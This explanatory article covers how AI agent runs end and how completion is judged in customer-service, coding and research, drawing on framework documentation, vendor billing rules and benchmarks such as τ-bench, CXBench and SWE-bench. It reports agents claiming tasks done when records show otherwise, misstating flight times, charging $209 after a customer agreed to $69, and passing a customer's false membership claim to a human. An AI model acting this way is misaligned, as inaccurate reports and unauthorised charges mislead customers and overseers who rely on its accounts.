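# When an AI agent is done: completion criteria for customer-service, coding and research tasks

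## How an agent's run ends

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools. A plain chatbot only returns text, but an agent can also look up an order, edit a file, search the web or issue a refund. It uses each result to choose its next step, and repeats this until something ends the run. A run is one continuous attempt at one task, from the request to the moment the agent stops. Whether the agent is answering a customer, changing code or researching a question, someone has to decide when the run should end and, separately, whether the work is finished. Agent software often uses one signal for both decisions.

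### The agent loop

The model never touches a file or a payment system itself. It produces text, and some of that text takes the form of a tool call, which names a tool and the values to use with it (refund, order 1182, 80 dollars). A surrounding program, the runtime, carries out the call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a kit with which developers build agents on the company's Claude models, describes a cycle that goes roughly like this:

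1. The runtime sends the model its context: the request, the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the history so far.
2. The model produces output, which may be text, one or more tool calls, or both.
3. If there are tool calls, the runtime executes them and adds the results to the context.
4. The runtime sends the longer context back to the model, and the cycle starts again.
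5. When the model's output contains no tool call, the runtime returns the text as the final result and the loop ends.

OpenAI's *Running agents* describes nearly the same loop, but adds a branch in which the model hands the task to a specialist agent, which continues the loop.

Anthropic gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests in a file of login code. (A test is a small program that runs a piece of code and reports whether it behaved as expected.) In the first turn, the model calls a tool to run the tests, and the runtime returns three failures. In the second, it reads the code and the test file. In the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth, it replies only with text, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now," and the run ends because that message contains no tool call.

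The runtime ended this run because the fourth reply had no tool call, not because the tests passed. It would also have ended the run if the model had written the same sentence after the second turn, with nothing edited and three tests still failing.

### Stop signals

A stop signal is whatever the runtime treats as the instruction to end the run. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) examined 17 widely used agent frameworks, which are ready-made kits for building agents. For each one, they asked what determines whether the loop continues and where that signal comes from.

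The most common signal is a reply with no tool call, as in Anthropic's example. In the Python edition of OpenAI's *Running agents*, the model's output counts as final if it is text of the desired type and includes no tool calls. This rule needs no setup and works for any task, but a reply without a tool call can mean that the agent has finished, has a question for the user, has announced its next step without taking it, or has given up. OpenAI's documentation treats each pass from user message to final output as a single turn of a chat, after which the user may write again and restart the loop. In a support conversation, the signal therefore often means only that the customer can now reply. When Wang and colleagues ran agents under a no-tool-call rule, 45.5% of the runs stalled because the model wrote a message when it should have acted, which passed control to a user who had nothing to add.

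Some frameworks require the model to signal explicitly that it has finished. In Hugging Face's smolagents, the model has to call a special tool to submit its final answer. Vercel's *Loop Control*, part of the AI SDK manual, shows how to build the same thing. The developer adds a tool named "done" with no code behind it and requires the model to call a tool at every step, so plain text can no longer end the run. When the model calls "done", there is nothing to execute and the loop stops. An older variant, in the CAMEL framework, searches the generated text for a fixed phrase that means the task is complete. A finish tool is harder to trigger by mistake than a text-only reply, but in both designs the model still decides when to stop.

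A runtime can also stop on a typed event, a structured object that the program recognises by its type, without having to interpret text. LlamaIndex Workflows ends a run as soon as it receives a "StopEvent". Dify, a tool for building agents in a visual editor, lets the developer set a condition that ends the loop. The developer can therefore make the ending depend on something outside the model, such as the presence of a refund in the payment system. The drawback, Wang and colleagues note, is that someone has to write a new rule for each task. And if a StopEvent fires whenever the model reports that it has finished, the model still decides when the run ends.

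Finally, a run can end because it reaches a hard limit, or budget, on turns, time, money or tokens (the word fragments in which model use is metered), whatever its progress. The standard agent in Vercel's kit stops after 20 steps unless the developer chooses another number. According to the manual, the limit is meant to prevent runaway loops and the bills that follow. Another agent type in the same kit has no default limit. Wang and colleagues found defaults of 5 in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, 10 in the home-automation system Home Assistant and 500 in the coding agent OpenHands. These defaults are too far apart to be estimates of how long a task takes. Wang and colleagues rightly classify the hard limit as "Backstop, not evidence of task completion".

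The login example shows that a turn limit can end a run regardless of how far the task has progressed. Anthropic points out that a cap of two turns would have stopped the run before the edit. A cap of three would have stopped it just after the tests passed, because the closing message needs its own turn. The developer would then have received an error and no final answer, even though the agent had fixed the bug.

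An agent's run can stop before it is finished. For example, the agent may need a person's permission to spend money or delete something, so the loop stops and waits. OpenAI advises developers to treat this as a paused run and resume it later from the same state.

### The survey of 17 frameworks

In 13 of the 17 frameworks, a run normally ends when the model emits a signal, which can be a reply without a tool call, a call to a finish tool or a marker in the text. Wang and colleagues classed three others, LlamaIndex, Dify and Semantic Kernel, as runtime-owned, meaning that framework code computes from structured state whether to end the run. They left CrewAI unclassified because its documentation describes a cap on iterations but no rule for a normal ending.

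Semantic Kernel is counted among the three because of its iteration cap, which takes the decision to stop away from the model but doesn't test whether the task is finished. Only in the other two does the usual ending depend on a condition that a developer could connect to the task. LangGraph is counted among the 13 because its prebuilt agent stops when tool calls stop, but it also lets developers write their own stopping condition. The count describes what frameworks do in standard use, and a careful developer can do better with most of them.

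Wang and colleagues chose the 17 for coverage rather than by sampling, so the figure is not a precise estimate for agents in general. To check a different part of the field, they also read the source code of five runtimes that ship inside products, including voice assistants, home automation and coding agents. In all five, whether a run ends depends on the presence or absence of tool calls, in some cases with a cap as well. The pattern therefore holds fairly well for software in real use at the time of the survey, August and September 2026.

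### Stopped, claimed and done

"Finished" can mean that the run has stopped, that the agent claims the task is complete, or that the task is done. The runtime's log shows whether the run has stopped. A completion claim is the agent's statement or signal that the task is complete, given in its final message or by calling a finish tool. Whether the task is done can be determined only by comparing the state of the world with what somebody asked for.

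Software labels can make a run that has merely stopped look like a completed task. In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the label "success" means that "Claude finished the task normally". But the loop ends on any message without a tool call, even one reporting failure, and nothing inspects the login code first unless the developer adds a check. The lower-level label "end_turn", described in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, means only that the model completed one response. Vercel's *isLoopFinished* describes a setting that lets the agent run until the model is "truly done", which it defines as having stopped making tool calls. The most extreme case in the survey is OpenHands, whose code defines the status FINISHED as having completed the current task and has a separate status, STUCK, for an agent that cannot proceed. A reply with text and no tool call sets the status to FINISHED,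 even if the agent has stopped halfway through the task.

Some frameworks record in much more detail why a run stopped. Strands Agents, for example, has separate labels for runs that hit a turn limit, runs that hit a token limit, refusals and pauses. But these labels don't show whether the task is done.

Wang and colleagues describe a real case in which the three answers differ. In a telecom test, an agent had to raise a phone's data speed to at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the model called the finish tool anyway and the runtime stopped. The run had ended and the agent had claimed completion, but the customer's connection was still too slow.

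An invented refund request illustrates every combination of what the agent claims and what actually happened. A customer has returned a pair of boots and wants her 80 dollars back. The shop's rules allow the refund, and the agent can look up orders, issue refunds and write to her. For simplicity, the task counts as done when the payment system shows one refund of 80 dollars to her card.

| | The payment system shows the refund | The payment system shows no refund |
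|---|---|---|
| **The agent says it has refunded her** | The claim is true and the run can end. | False success. She leaves satisfied and finds out when the money fails to arrive. |
| **The agent makes no such claim** | The work is done but nobody has told her. If the agent carries on, it may refund her twice. | The task is open. The agent may still be working, waiting for an order number or passing her to a colleague. |

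False success is a completion claim made when the recorded state of the system shows that the task was not done. It is usually the worst cell, because people have less reason to check a task reported as done than one that still looks open. The lower left cell deserves more attention than it gets. It includes the run that fixed the login bug but returned an error, and every run in which an agent finishes the job and then repeats it. How often agents land in each cell has to be measured, and Wang and colleagues found that the reliability of a model's reports changes with the stage of the task.

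The table works only because there is a payment record to consult. Test suites for support agents also rely on records. τ²-bench, which sets agents to work with simulated customers, grades its retail tasks by comparing the shop's database with the expected result, whatever the agent has told the customer. In its telecom section, 20 of the 114 tasks count as done only if the agent transfers the customer to a person, so a task can be done before the customer's problem is solved.

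### What "done" refers to

The completion standard is what the people who receive the work would count as finished, whether or not anyone has written it down. The customer with the boots wants the right amount refunded once, to the right card, and wants to know when to expect it, but she will probably write only "I'd like a refund please". *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) catalogues agent failures from 55 earlier studies and lists the ambiguous goal as a failure in its own right. In its example, a music student tells a tutoring agent "this is too slow", which could refer to the playback, the pace of the lessons or the timing of a passage. An agent that picks the wrong meaning can carry out a sensible plan without error and still not fix what the student was complaining about.

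A completion condition is a checkable statement of the standard someone sets for a run. For a refund on a pair of boots, the condition might be that the payment system shows exactly one refund of 80 dollars to the original card, and that the last message to the customer states the amount and the expected date. A check is any procedure that tests whether the condition holds. A program can query the payment system, a person can read the message, and a second model can grade the agent's work.

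Sometimes nobody can check the standard directly, or checking takes too much work, so a proxy is used instead. A proxy is a measurable sign that does not always match the standard. For example, a shop might treat a refund request as settled if the customer does not write again within a day. But the customer may be silent because she has her money, because she believes a false promise, or because she has given up on the shop.

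A completion condition makes it possible to tell whether a run ended at the wrong time. Premature termination means ending a run before the condition holds, although work could continue. Zhou and colleagues list it as "Stopping Too Early". *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs it with the opposite error, a termination miss, in which the agent continues past completion with steps that are unnecessary or never end. The paper lists step loops separately. In a step loop, an agent repeats earlier steps without good reason, which can happen before or after the task is done.

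A limit that stops stuck agents sooner also interrupts more agents that are making progress. A cap of 20 steps halts an agent that is going in circles, but it also halts one that needs 25 steps to finish. The step count can't distinguish the two, so the developer needs a completion condition suited to the task. In a support chat, the customer's problem must be resolved or properly handed over, in a way that the company's rules allow and its records confirm. A code change must do what was requested without breaking what already worked, in a form that the maintainers will accept. A research question is finished when the evidence is good enough for the answer's intended use, and no database records whether it is.

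## Customer service: when a conversation counts as resolved

Some vendors of customer-service agents charge for each conversation the agent resolves, so they have to publish their own rules for what counts as a resolution. The count determines the buyer's bill and appears in the buyer's reports as the share of customers the agent helped without human involvement. Two vendors, Intercom and Zendesk, judge resolution from the conversation itself. Academic tests of support agents check the company's database instead, which catches some errors that the vendors' rules miss but overlooks others.

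### Fin: thanks, or 24 hours of silence

Under its September 2026 terms, Intercom charges $0.99 per "outcome" for its support agent, Fin. In support work, an outcome is either a resolution or a "procedure handoff". Companies that use Fin with another vendor's helpdesk also pay a base fee of $49 a month, which covers the first 50 outcomes.

For a resolution, Fin must have given an actual answer. A reply to a greeting isn't enough. After that, the count depends on what the customer does:

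- If the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks" or "That helped", Intercom counts a confirmed resolution.
- If the customer asks for nothing more and stays silent for 24 hours after Fin's last answer, Intercom counts an assumed resolution.
- If Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer never replied, Intercom records no resolution and charges nothing.
- If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution, even when the return falls in a later billing period.

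Intercom charges at most once per conversation, however many questions Fin answers in it.

A procedure is a set of steps that the buyer writes for Fin, such as collecting the details of a damaged item. If the buyer designed the procedure to end by passing the customer to a person or an automated workflow, Intercom counts an outcome when Fin reaches that step. It doesn't charge for what it calls an escalation, where Fin passes the customer on because they asked for a human, showed frustration or met a general rule that the buyer has set for all conversations. It also doesn't charge if a technical error stops the procedure.

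According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's guide for users of its own helpdesk, a chat still counts as resolved if a staff member takes over or closes it after Fin has answered, unless Fin had escalated it. A buyer can also set Fin to collect information before it passes a customer on. If the customer asks for a person and then goes quiet without supplying that information, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. This is hard to defend, because the customer asked for a person and didn't get one.

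### Zendesk: 72 quiet hours and a model's reading

Since 18 May 2026, Zendesk has sorted conversations into three tiers. An assisted escalation is a conversation that the AI agent passed to a person, perhaps after identifying the customer or collecting some details. For the other two tiers, the agent must have responded to the customer's question and the customer must not have asked for further help. After 72 hours without a follow-up, a large language model assesses from the text of the conversation whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Conversations that pass this check are verified resolutions, and the rest are contained resolutions.

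Assisted escalations and contained resolutions don't use up the buyer's allowance of resolutions, so in effect the buyer pays only for verified ones. Zendesk has also used "automated resolution" as a reporting status, which required the agent only to recognise the type of request and give a response. A manager comparing a dashboard with an invoice should therefore check which definition applies to each number.

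### Six chats under both rules

The table below applies the two rules to six invented chats with the shop that sold the boots. The last column shows what someone would find by checking the shop's records.

| What happens in the chat | Fin | Zendesk | The shop's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives the correct deadline for returning the boots. The customer writes "thanks". | Confirmed resolution, $0.99 | Verified after 72 hours if the model accepts the text | The deadline matches her order. |
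| The agent gives the correct deadline. The customer is silent. | Assumed resolution after 24 hours, $0.99 | Verified after 72 hours if the model accepts the text | The deadline matches. Nothing shows whether she needed more help. |
| The agent gives a deadline that is a week too late. The customer is silent. | Assumed resolution after 24 hours, $0.99 | Open: depends on whether the model can tell that the date is wrong | The deadline is wrong. |
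| The agent asks for an order number. The customer is silent. | No resolution, no charge | Open: the tiers don't cover a question from the agent | Nobody has done anything for her. |
| The agent collects details of a damaged pair and passes her to the claims team, as the shop planned. | Procedure handoff, $0.99 | Assisted escalation, no charge | The agent's part is done if the team received the right details. Her claim is still open. |
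| The agent says that it has refunded 80 dollars. The customer writes "thanks". | Confirmed resolution, $0.99 | Open: depends on whether the model believes the agent | There is no refund. This is a false success. |

Fin's rule settles all six cases because it depends on events visible in the chat, such as who wrote last and whether the message was an answer or a question. For the same reason, it counts the wrong deadline and the missing refund as resolved. Intercom removes the charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation to complain, but the published rule has no such provision for a customer who opens a new conversation, phones the shop or disputes the payment with her bank.

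Zendesk's rule is more ambiguous. It isn't clear whether asking for an order number counts as having "responded to a customer's question". If it does, the model ought to reject the chat, which would then be a contained resolution and free. The chat with the wrong deadline is a harder case, because it differs from the one with the correct deadline only in the date, and only the order record shows which date is right. Zendesk's description mentions only the text of the conversation, so the model has no evident way to tell the two chats apart. The same is true of the refund.

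Zendesk's wording also leaves a small gap. It defines a contained resolution as one where the customer gave no feedback on the agent's answer. If "thanks" counts as feedback and the model still rejects the chat, the chat fits none of the three tiers.

### What silence can show

As with the refund request earlier, a customer's silence doesn't show whether she got what she needed. The vendor knows only that she didn't write again in that chat during the period it monitored, and she may have phoned instead.

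A longer waiting period helps if customers notice a wrong answer quickly and come back to the same place, but it doesn't help much when the consequences come later. If the agent tells a customer that her refund will arrive within five working days, she has no reason to write again until both vendors' periods have ended. A customer who was given the wrong return deadline will learn of the mistake when the shop refuses her boots.

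Intercom is right not to count a customer's silence as a resolution when Fin has just asked a question, because Fin still needs the customer's reply to finish the task. But silence after an answer counts as a resolution whether or not the answer was any good. Intercom openly acknowledges that if a frustrated customer reads Fin's answer and leaves, the conversation is an assumed resolution, and the buyer pays for it unless Fin detected the frustration and escalated.

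Unlike a timer, Zendesk's model can reject a chat in which the agent dodged the question or answered a different one. But Zendesk still relies heavily on the absence of further contact, including in its advertising. It credits ShopBack, a shopping-rewards platform, with resolving 70% of incoming tickets by automation, and describes these as "actual resolutions that don't require follow-up". Tickets without a follow-up may well be solved, but someone at ShopBack would have to check a sample to estimate how many are.

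### The vendor's count sets its fee

Paying per resolution appeals to buyers because they no longer pay for failed attempts. But the vendor defines what counts as a resolution, decides which conversations qualify, and earns more when more of them do. According to TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes*, Zendesk promises that a dedicated evaluation model will independently verify every resolution. That model may be independent of the agent, but it belongs to Zendesk, which also bills the buyer.

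*Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025), a customer's post on Intercom's forum, describes how the pricing can discourage staff from stepping in early. The customer's company makes photography equipment for museums and theme parks, where a broken machine quickly leaves annoyed visitors queuing. When his staff saw Fin give a venue the wrong instructions, they stepped in at once. The venue hadn't yet asked for a person, so Intercom counted the conversation as an assumed resolution and charged for it. To avoid the fee, the staff would have had to watch a stressed customer try the wrong steps first. During a server failure, by his account, each reply to an affected customer cost the company about a dollar.

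According to bosbeest, Intercom's reason for the rule is that a buyer could otherwise interrupt after every correct answer and never pay, which is a real problem. Another customer in the thread suggested letting staff cancel the charge and investigating accounts that did so unusually often. An Intercom support engineer agreed that stepping in can be good judgement. For outages, he suggested putting up a banner and switching Fin off.

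A few months later, bosbeest (2025) reviewed four weeks of tickets in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. Fin had taken part in 40, and Intercom's system had marked 16 (40%) as resolved. He judged that Fin had not solved 9 of the 16, which leaves 7 of 40, or 17.5% (his post says 12.5%, which doesn't match his counts). The sample is small and comes from one company with unusual support needs, and the reviewer was an already unhappy customer, so we can't infer Fin's error rate elsewhere. But it shows that a resolution rate can change a lot when someone reads the tickets.

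Intercom announced on 21 May 2025 that a staff reply after Fin's answer would cancel the charge. It then withdrew the announcement, saying it had described its billing incorrectly. Its September 2026 terms still count a chat with such a reply as resolved if the customer has had an answer and hasn't asked for more help.

Both vendors offer some protection. Intercom lets buyers set spending limits and escalation rules, and view the conversations they were charged for. In May 2026, Zendesk added a table of the tickets it had counted as automated resolutions (Zendesk, 2026). According to *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, the table also shows each ticket's tier, and Zendesk no longer charges for automatic replies sent while sorting incoming requests. The lists of conversations and tickets are probably the most useful of these measures, because a buyer can check a sample against order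 and payment records. Neither vendor's published rule includes that check.

### When a handoff finishes the task

Transferring a customer to a colleague can be the correct end of an agent's task. The agent may lack permission to approve a claim, or the shop may want a person to deal with injuries and complaints. In those cases, transferring the customer promptly is better than continuing to try. Some of τ²-bench's telecom tasks count as done only if the agent transfers the customer.

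When the agent hands off the damaged-boots claim, Intercom charges 99 cents, the same as for a full answer, and Zendesk charges nothing. Intercom's fee also depends on where the company using the agent wrote the instruction to pass damage claims to the claims team. Intercom bills for the transfer if the instruction is part of a procedure but not if it is among the general escalation rules, though the customer reaches the same team either way.

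The billing category is of little use for judging the agent's work. A handoff is better judged by whether the customer needed a person, whether the transfer took place and whether the colleague received a correct account of the problem. A company that counts handoffs as failures will push its agent to hold on to customers it can't help, but if every handoff counts as a success, the agent can score well by transferring everyone.

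### Scoring by the final database

Researchers who build a simulated shop don't have to guess from a customer's silence whether the problem was resolved. In τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, a language model plays a customer with a particular goal, and the agent gets a written policy and tools that can read and change a database. Because the researchers know what the customer wants and what the policy allows, they can work out in advance what the final database should contain. A program then compares this with the actual database at the end of the conversation.

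*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) lists other checks a task can include. A program may test whether the agent called a particular tool or whether a certain status holds. A task may also have a plain-language condition, for example that the agent should not cancel a given reservation. The run then passes or fails as a whole.

Researchers usually repeat each task, because an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. When Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5 four times on each retail task, it passed 79% of the runs. It passed at least once on 92% of the tasks, but all four times on only 58%. The 58% figure matters more to a shop that gets the same request every day.

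A database comparison would catch the refund that the agent never issued, because the payment record would be missing. Telling a customer the wrong return deadline doesn't change the database, so the comparison would miss that error unless the task also included a separate check on what the agent said.

The comparison also ignores how the agent reached the result. An agent could process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still leave the database in the correct state. *τ-bench* acknowledged this limit, as *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

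### Right result, wrong procedure

Cao and colleagues call this a corrupt success, meaning a run that ends in the correct state even though the agent broke a rule or misinformed the customer along the way. Unlike in a false success, the records show the right result.

To measure it, they ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times per task. GPT-5 then served as grader, a model that judges the work of another. It received the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript with the tool results, and it checked six conditions:

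- The agent's actions complied with the policy.
- Its statements about the policy were accurate.
- Its claims about what it had done matched its tool calls.
- The prices, dates and other data it gave matched the tool results.
- It respected what the customer had asked for.
- It answered the customer's direct questions, or explained why it didn't.

Each condition gets a 1 or a 0. Cao and colleagues multiply the benchmark's own score, U, by all six marks:

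U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆

A single zero therefore turns a success into a failure. The last column of the table shows the share of the benchmark's successes that failed at least one condition, calculated from the rounded rates.

| Agent and domain | Success on the benchmark | Success with all six conditions | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
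| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

A shop choosing between Kimi and Mistral would pick Mistral on the benchmark's score but Kimi on the stricter one. Consistency also falls. With the six conditions applied, GPT-5 passed all four attempts on 24% of the retail tasks, and no result in the study was higher.

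Some of the violations would do real harm. In one run, Kimi moved a customer to the flights the task required, so the database was correct, but it told him the second flight left at 5 pm when the tool result showed 11 pm. In another run, Mistral charged $209 after the customer had agreed to $69.

When an agent hands a case to a human, it can pass on an error, as GPT-5 did in one benchmark test. A simulated customer complained about a delayed flight and falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular". She insisted and asked for more compensation, and the agent transferred her to a human colleague with a note that began "Gold member" and asked the colleague to consider an exception. The benchmark gave the agent full marks because it checked only that the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. The colleague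 would have had little reason to doubt the note and might have granted compensation the customer wasn't entitled to.

Cao and colleagues found other bad handoffs among the runs with full marks. Agents transferred customers whose requests they could have handled themselves, left a pending question unanswered before a transfer, or promised a transfer and never made it.

The database check can also be too strict. One simulated customer wanted to cancel a ticket because of a family emergency. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel it, change its date or add insurance, and offered a new booking for $186 instead. The customer accepted, but the simulator ended the session in the same message, so GPT-5 had no turn left to make the booking. GPT-5 received full marks because the database hadn't changed. If it had made the booking, which the policy allowed and the customer wanted, it would have scored zero.

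People checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94–95% for each agent, so false alarms aren't the main concern with the 27–78% figures. The review didn't measure how many violations the grader missed, and the grader, GPT-5, scored its own runs along with the others. The larger problem, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method treats a misstated baggage allowance and an unauthorised charge alike. The percentages therefore count successes with any violation, and the share that would seriously hurt a customer must be smaller.

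### Required steps in regulated services

In banking or insurance, the law may govern how an agent handles a request. Yu and colleagues start from Regulation E, an American banking rule. If a customer reports an error by phone and the bank requires written confirmation, the bank must tell her so and give her the address to send it to. A check of the dispute record would pass an agent that filed the dispute correctly but never gave her this notice.

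The CXBench benchmark has 120 tasks, 20 each in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Its 53 "rule cards" each link a requirement to the evidence that should appear in the record of the conversation. A program checks requirements such as the order of steps, and a grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks those that depend on wording, such as whether the agent promised a result it couldn't guarantee. A run passes on procedure only if it passes both sets of checks. The outcome is checked separately against the final business records.

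The test already prevents one kind of violation, because the agent can only prepare a draft, which the surrounding software submits after the customer has confirmed the important details. Even so, most runs with the right outcome failed the procedural checks. Of 840 runs across seven models, 582 (69.3%) reached the right outcome, and only 116 (13.8%) also passed the checks. Yu and colleagues call the other 466 runs with the right outcome false-passes. They make up 55.5% of all runs and 80.1% of those with the right outcome.

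Checking procedure as well as outcome again changes how the models compare. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each reached the right outcome in 77.5% of their runs, but GLM passed both checks in 21.7% and DeepSeek in 13.3%. The domains differ even more. In banking, 94.3% of runs had the right outcome, but only 5.7% passed both checks. In healthcare, only 13.6% had the right outcome, so the agents' main problem there was completing the task.

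These rates depend heavily on the list of rules. A run fails if it fails a single item, however minor. Some items come from companies' working procedures and have no direct basis in law. An insurance rule about reading the policy summary before checking the caller's authority failed in 47 of the false-passes. In an extra experiment with GPT-5.4, the agent passed both checks in 0.8% of its runs when it could submit requests itself. After Yu and colleagues removed the rules about how requests should be submitted, 18.3% of the same conversations passed.

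The results also depend on the grader, whose judgement is the only basis for 329 of the 466 false-passes. Yu and colleagues compared it with one expert on 120 conversations that they had also used to refine it. The expert agreed with 83 of its 87 failures but only 23 of its 33 passes, which suggests that the grader was more often too lenient than too harsh. Software engineers reviewed the translation of the regulations into rules, and the team says that a false-pass is not a finding of illegality. Yu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra only as a second grader, not as one of the seven agents, so the rates may not hold for the newest models. CXBench still gives good reason to write required notices and confirmations into the standard for a regulated task, because the outcome record won't show whether the agent gave them.

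### One deployed agent, three measures

Conversations with real customers have no expected database to compare against, so a company has to combine several imperfect measures. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* for an agent that answers questions about a referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. The agent can look up rules and customer records but can't change anything, so it has to hand over requests that need action.

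For eight days, the team randomly assigned customers to this agent or to the company's existing bot, which followed 20 scripted scenarios. Each system handled about 17,500 conversations.

| Measure | Scripted bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a human operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Average satisfaction score | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Expert-reviewed interactions with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
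| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |

Stoianov and colleagues call the first measure automation and warn that closing a conversation doesn't necessarily mean resolving it. Automation rose by 17.5 percentage points, and operators spent 30% less time per customer. Satisfaction fell slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Customers rated only about one conversation in ten, so the score is weak evidence of how satisfied the other customers were.

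The experts' reviews show a large drop in errors. The experts didn't know which system they were judging, and an error counted when at least three of five chose the same category. Most of the drop came from actions unrelated to the customer's need, which fell from 17.1% to 1.5%. Irrelevant advice rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, but this could be chance. In a separate review of 722 of the new agent's interactions, 0.7% contained a critical error.

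With the new agent, about 45% of the repeat contact within five days came after the first 24 hours. This suggests that a company with a waiting period of only one day will miss many of the customers who come back. Some of those customers will have had a new question, so a repeat contact doesn't always mean that the first answer failed.

An earlier trial shows why the automation rate can't be used to measure correctness. The team compared several versions of the agent before choosing one. A version trained to imitate a stronger model's conversations closed 82.2% without an operator, close to the chosen version's 84.4%. But experts found critical errors in 3.1% of its conversations, against 0.9% for the chosen version, and statements unsupported by the available records in 5.0% of its answers, against 0.6%.

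Over four full weeks after the launch, average automation was between 84.4% and 87.8%, higher than in the eight-day test. But satisfaction was lower, at 4.08 to 4.10, and experts found errors in 12.1% of 13,615 reviewed consultations. A manager who tracked only the automation rate would have missed both. Stoianov and colleagues caution that the mix of customers and the review samples may have changed, so these figures don't establish that the agent got worse.

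## Coding: from passing tests to a change that can be merged

A company needs a record, such as the one in its payment system, to check a support agent's claim. Code is easier to check in one respect, because anyone can run the changed program and see what it does. Many projects also already have thousands of tests, which an agent can run after every edit. But a test covers only the cases its writer thought of, and it can't show whether the project's maintainers would accept the code.

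### One bug, six standards

Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, once had a bug that let usernames end in a line break, although its rules should have allowed only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. The patterns for valid names ended in `$`, which in Python matches both the end of a text and the spot just before a final line break. Django's programmers had to replace `$` with `\Z`, which matches only the very end, in two places, because one rule covers names in ASCII letters and another covers names in any alphabet. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes this bug among its examples.

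Suppose an agent receives a report of this bug. The table lists six standards its fix might have to meet, with invented examples of what could go wrong. A maintainer decides which changes go into a project, and merging a change means adding it to the project's main version.

| Standard | A fault it would catch | What it can miss | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code builds | A typing error that stops Django from loading | Anything to do with usernames | Seconds of computer time |
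| The test for the bug passes | A fix that still accepts "anna" plus a line break | The second rule, if the test tries only the first | Somebody has to write the test |
| The old tests still pass | A fix so strict that it turns away "anna.k" | Behaviour for which nobody wrote a test | Minutes or hours of computer time in a large project |
| Tests that the agent hasn't seen pass | A fix to only one of the two rules | Code that works but is hard to maintain | Somebody has to write more tests and keep them from the agent |
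| A maintainer would merge it | A third copy of the pattern where two would do | Trouble that appears only with real data | A skilled person's time for every change |
| It holds up in use | Errors for existing users whose names already end in a line break | Faults that no user has met yet | Weeks of waiting, at the users' expense |

Python has no separate build step, so "builds" here means only that Django loads. In languages such as Rust or C, a compiler has to translate the code before it can run, and it reports an error for certain kinds of mistakes.

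Checks that take a lot of work don't make the quick ones unnecessary. A maintainer who reads two changed lines could easily approve them without noticing that they break something in another file, which running the existing tests would show in minutes.

For a bug fix, Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends starting with a failing test. The agent writes a test that reproduces the bug, and the developer confirms that it fails for the expected reason and saves it. The agent then works on the fix, while a software rule prevents it from editing the test. Anthropic calls a pass under these conditions "proof the bug is gone", which goes too far. A test of only the ASCII rule would pass once that rule was fixed, even though Django would still accept the line break under the other rule. But writing the failing test first is sound, because a test that has never failed might not be testing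 the bug.

### How SWE-bench decides that an issue is solved

SWE-bench, a set of coding problems released in 2023, became a common way to measure how well agents fix bugs. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Each one pairs an issue, such as the report about usernames, with the change that resolved it. As OpenAI describes the scoring, two sets of tests decide whether an agent's change counts:

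- Tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed.
- Regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix and show whether the change has broken something unrelated.

The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Grading uses only the tests, without anyone reading the code, and the issue counts as solved only if they all pass, both those that check the fix and those that passed before it. An agent that fixes the bug but breaks one old test scores zero, the same as an agent that does nothing.

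Some of the original SWE-bench tests were too specific, some issues were too vague, and some tests passed or failed depending on the computer's setup. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

### When tests reject correct work

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and progress had slowed. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark, OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

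In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One issue asked for a tool that draws diagrams of Python code to show type hints, notes about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a correct solution that used another name failed before the tests checked any diagrams. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the issue didn't describe. In one case, the issue described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmers had fixed three faults at once and their tests covered all three.

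The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. An agent that solved every other problem and none of those 82 would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time.

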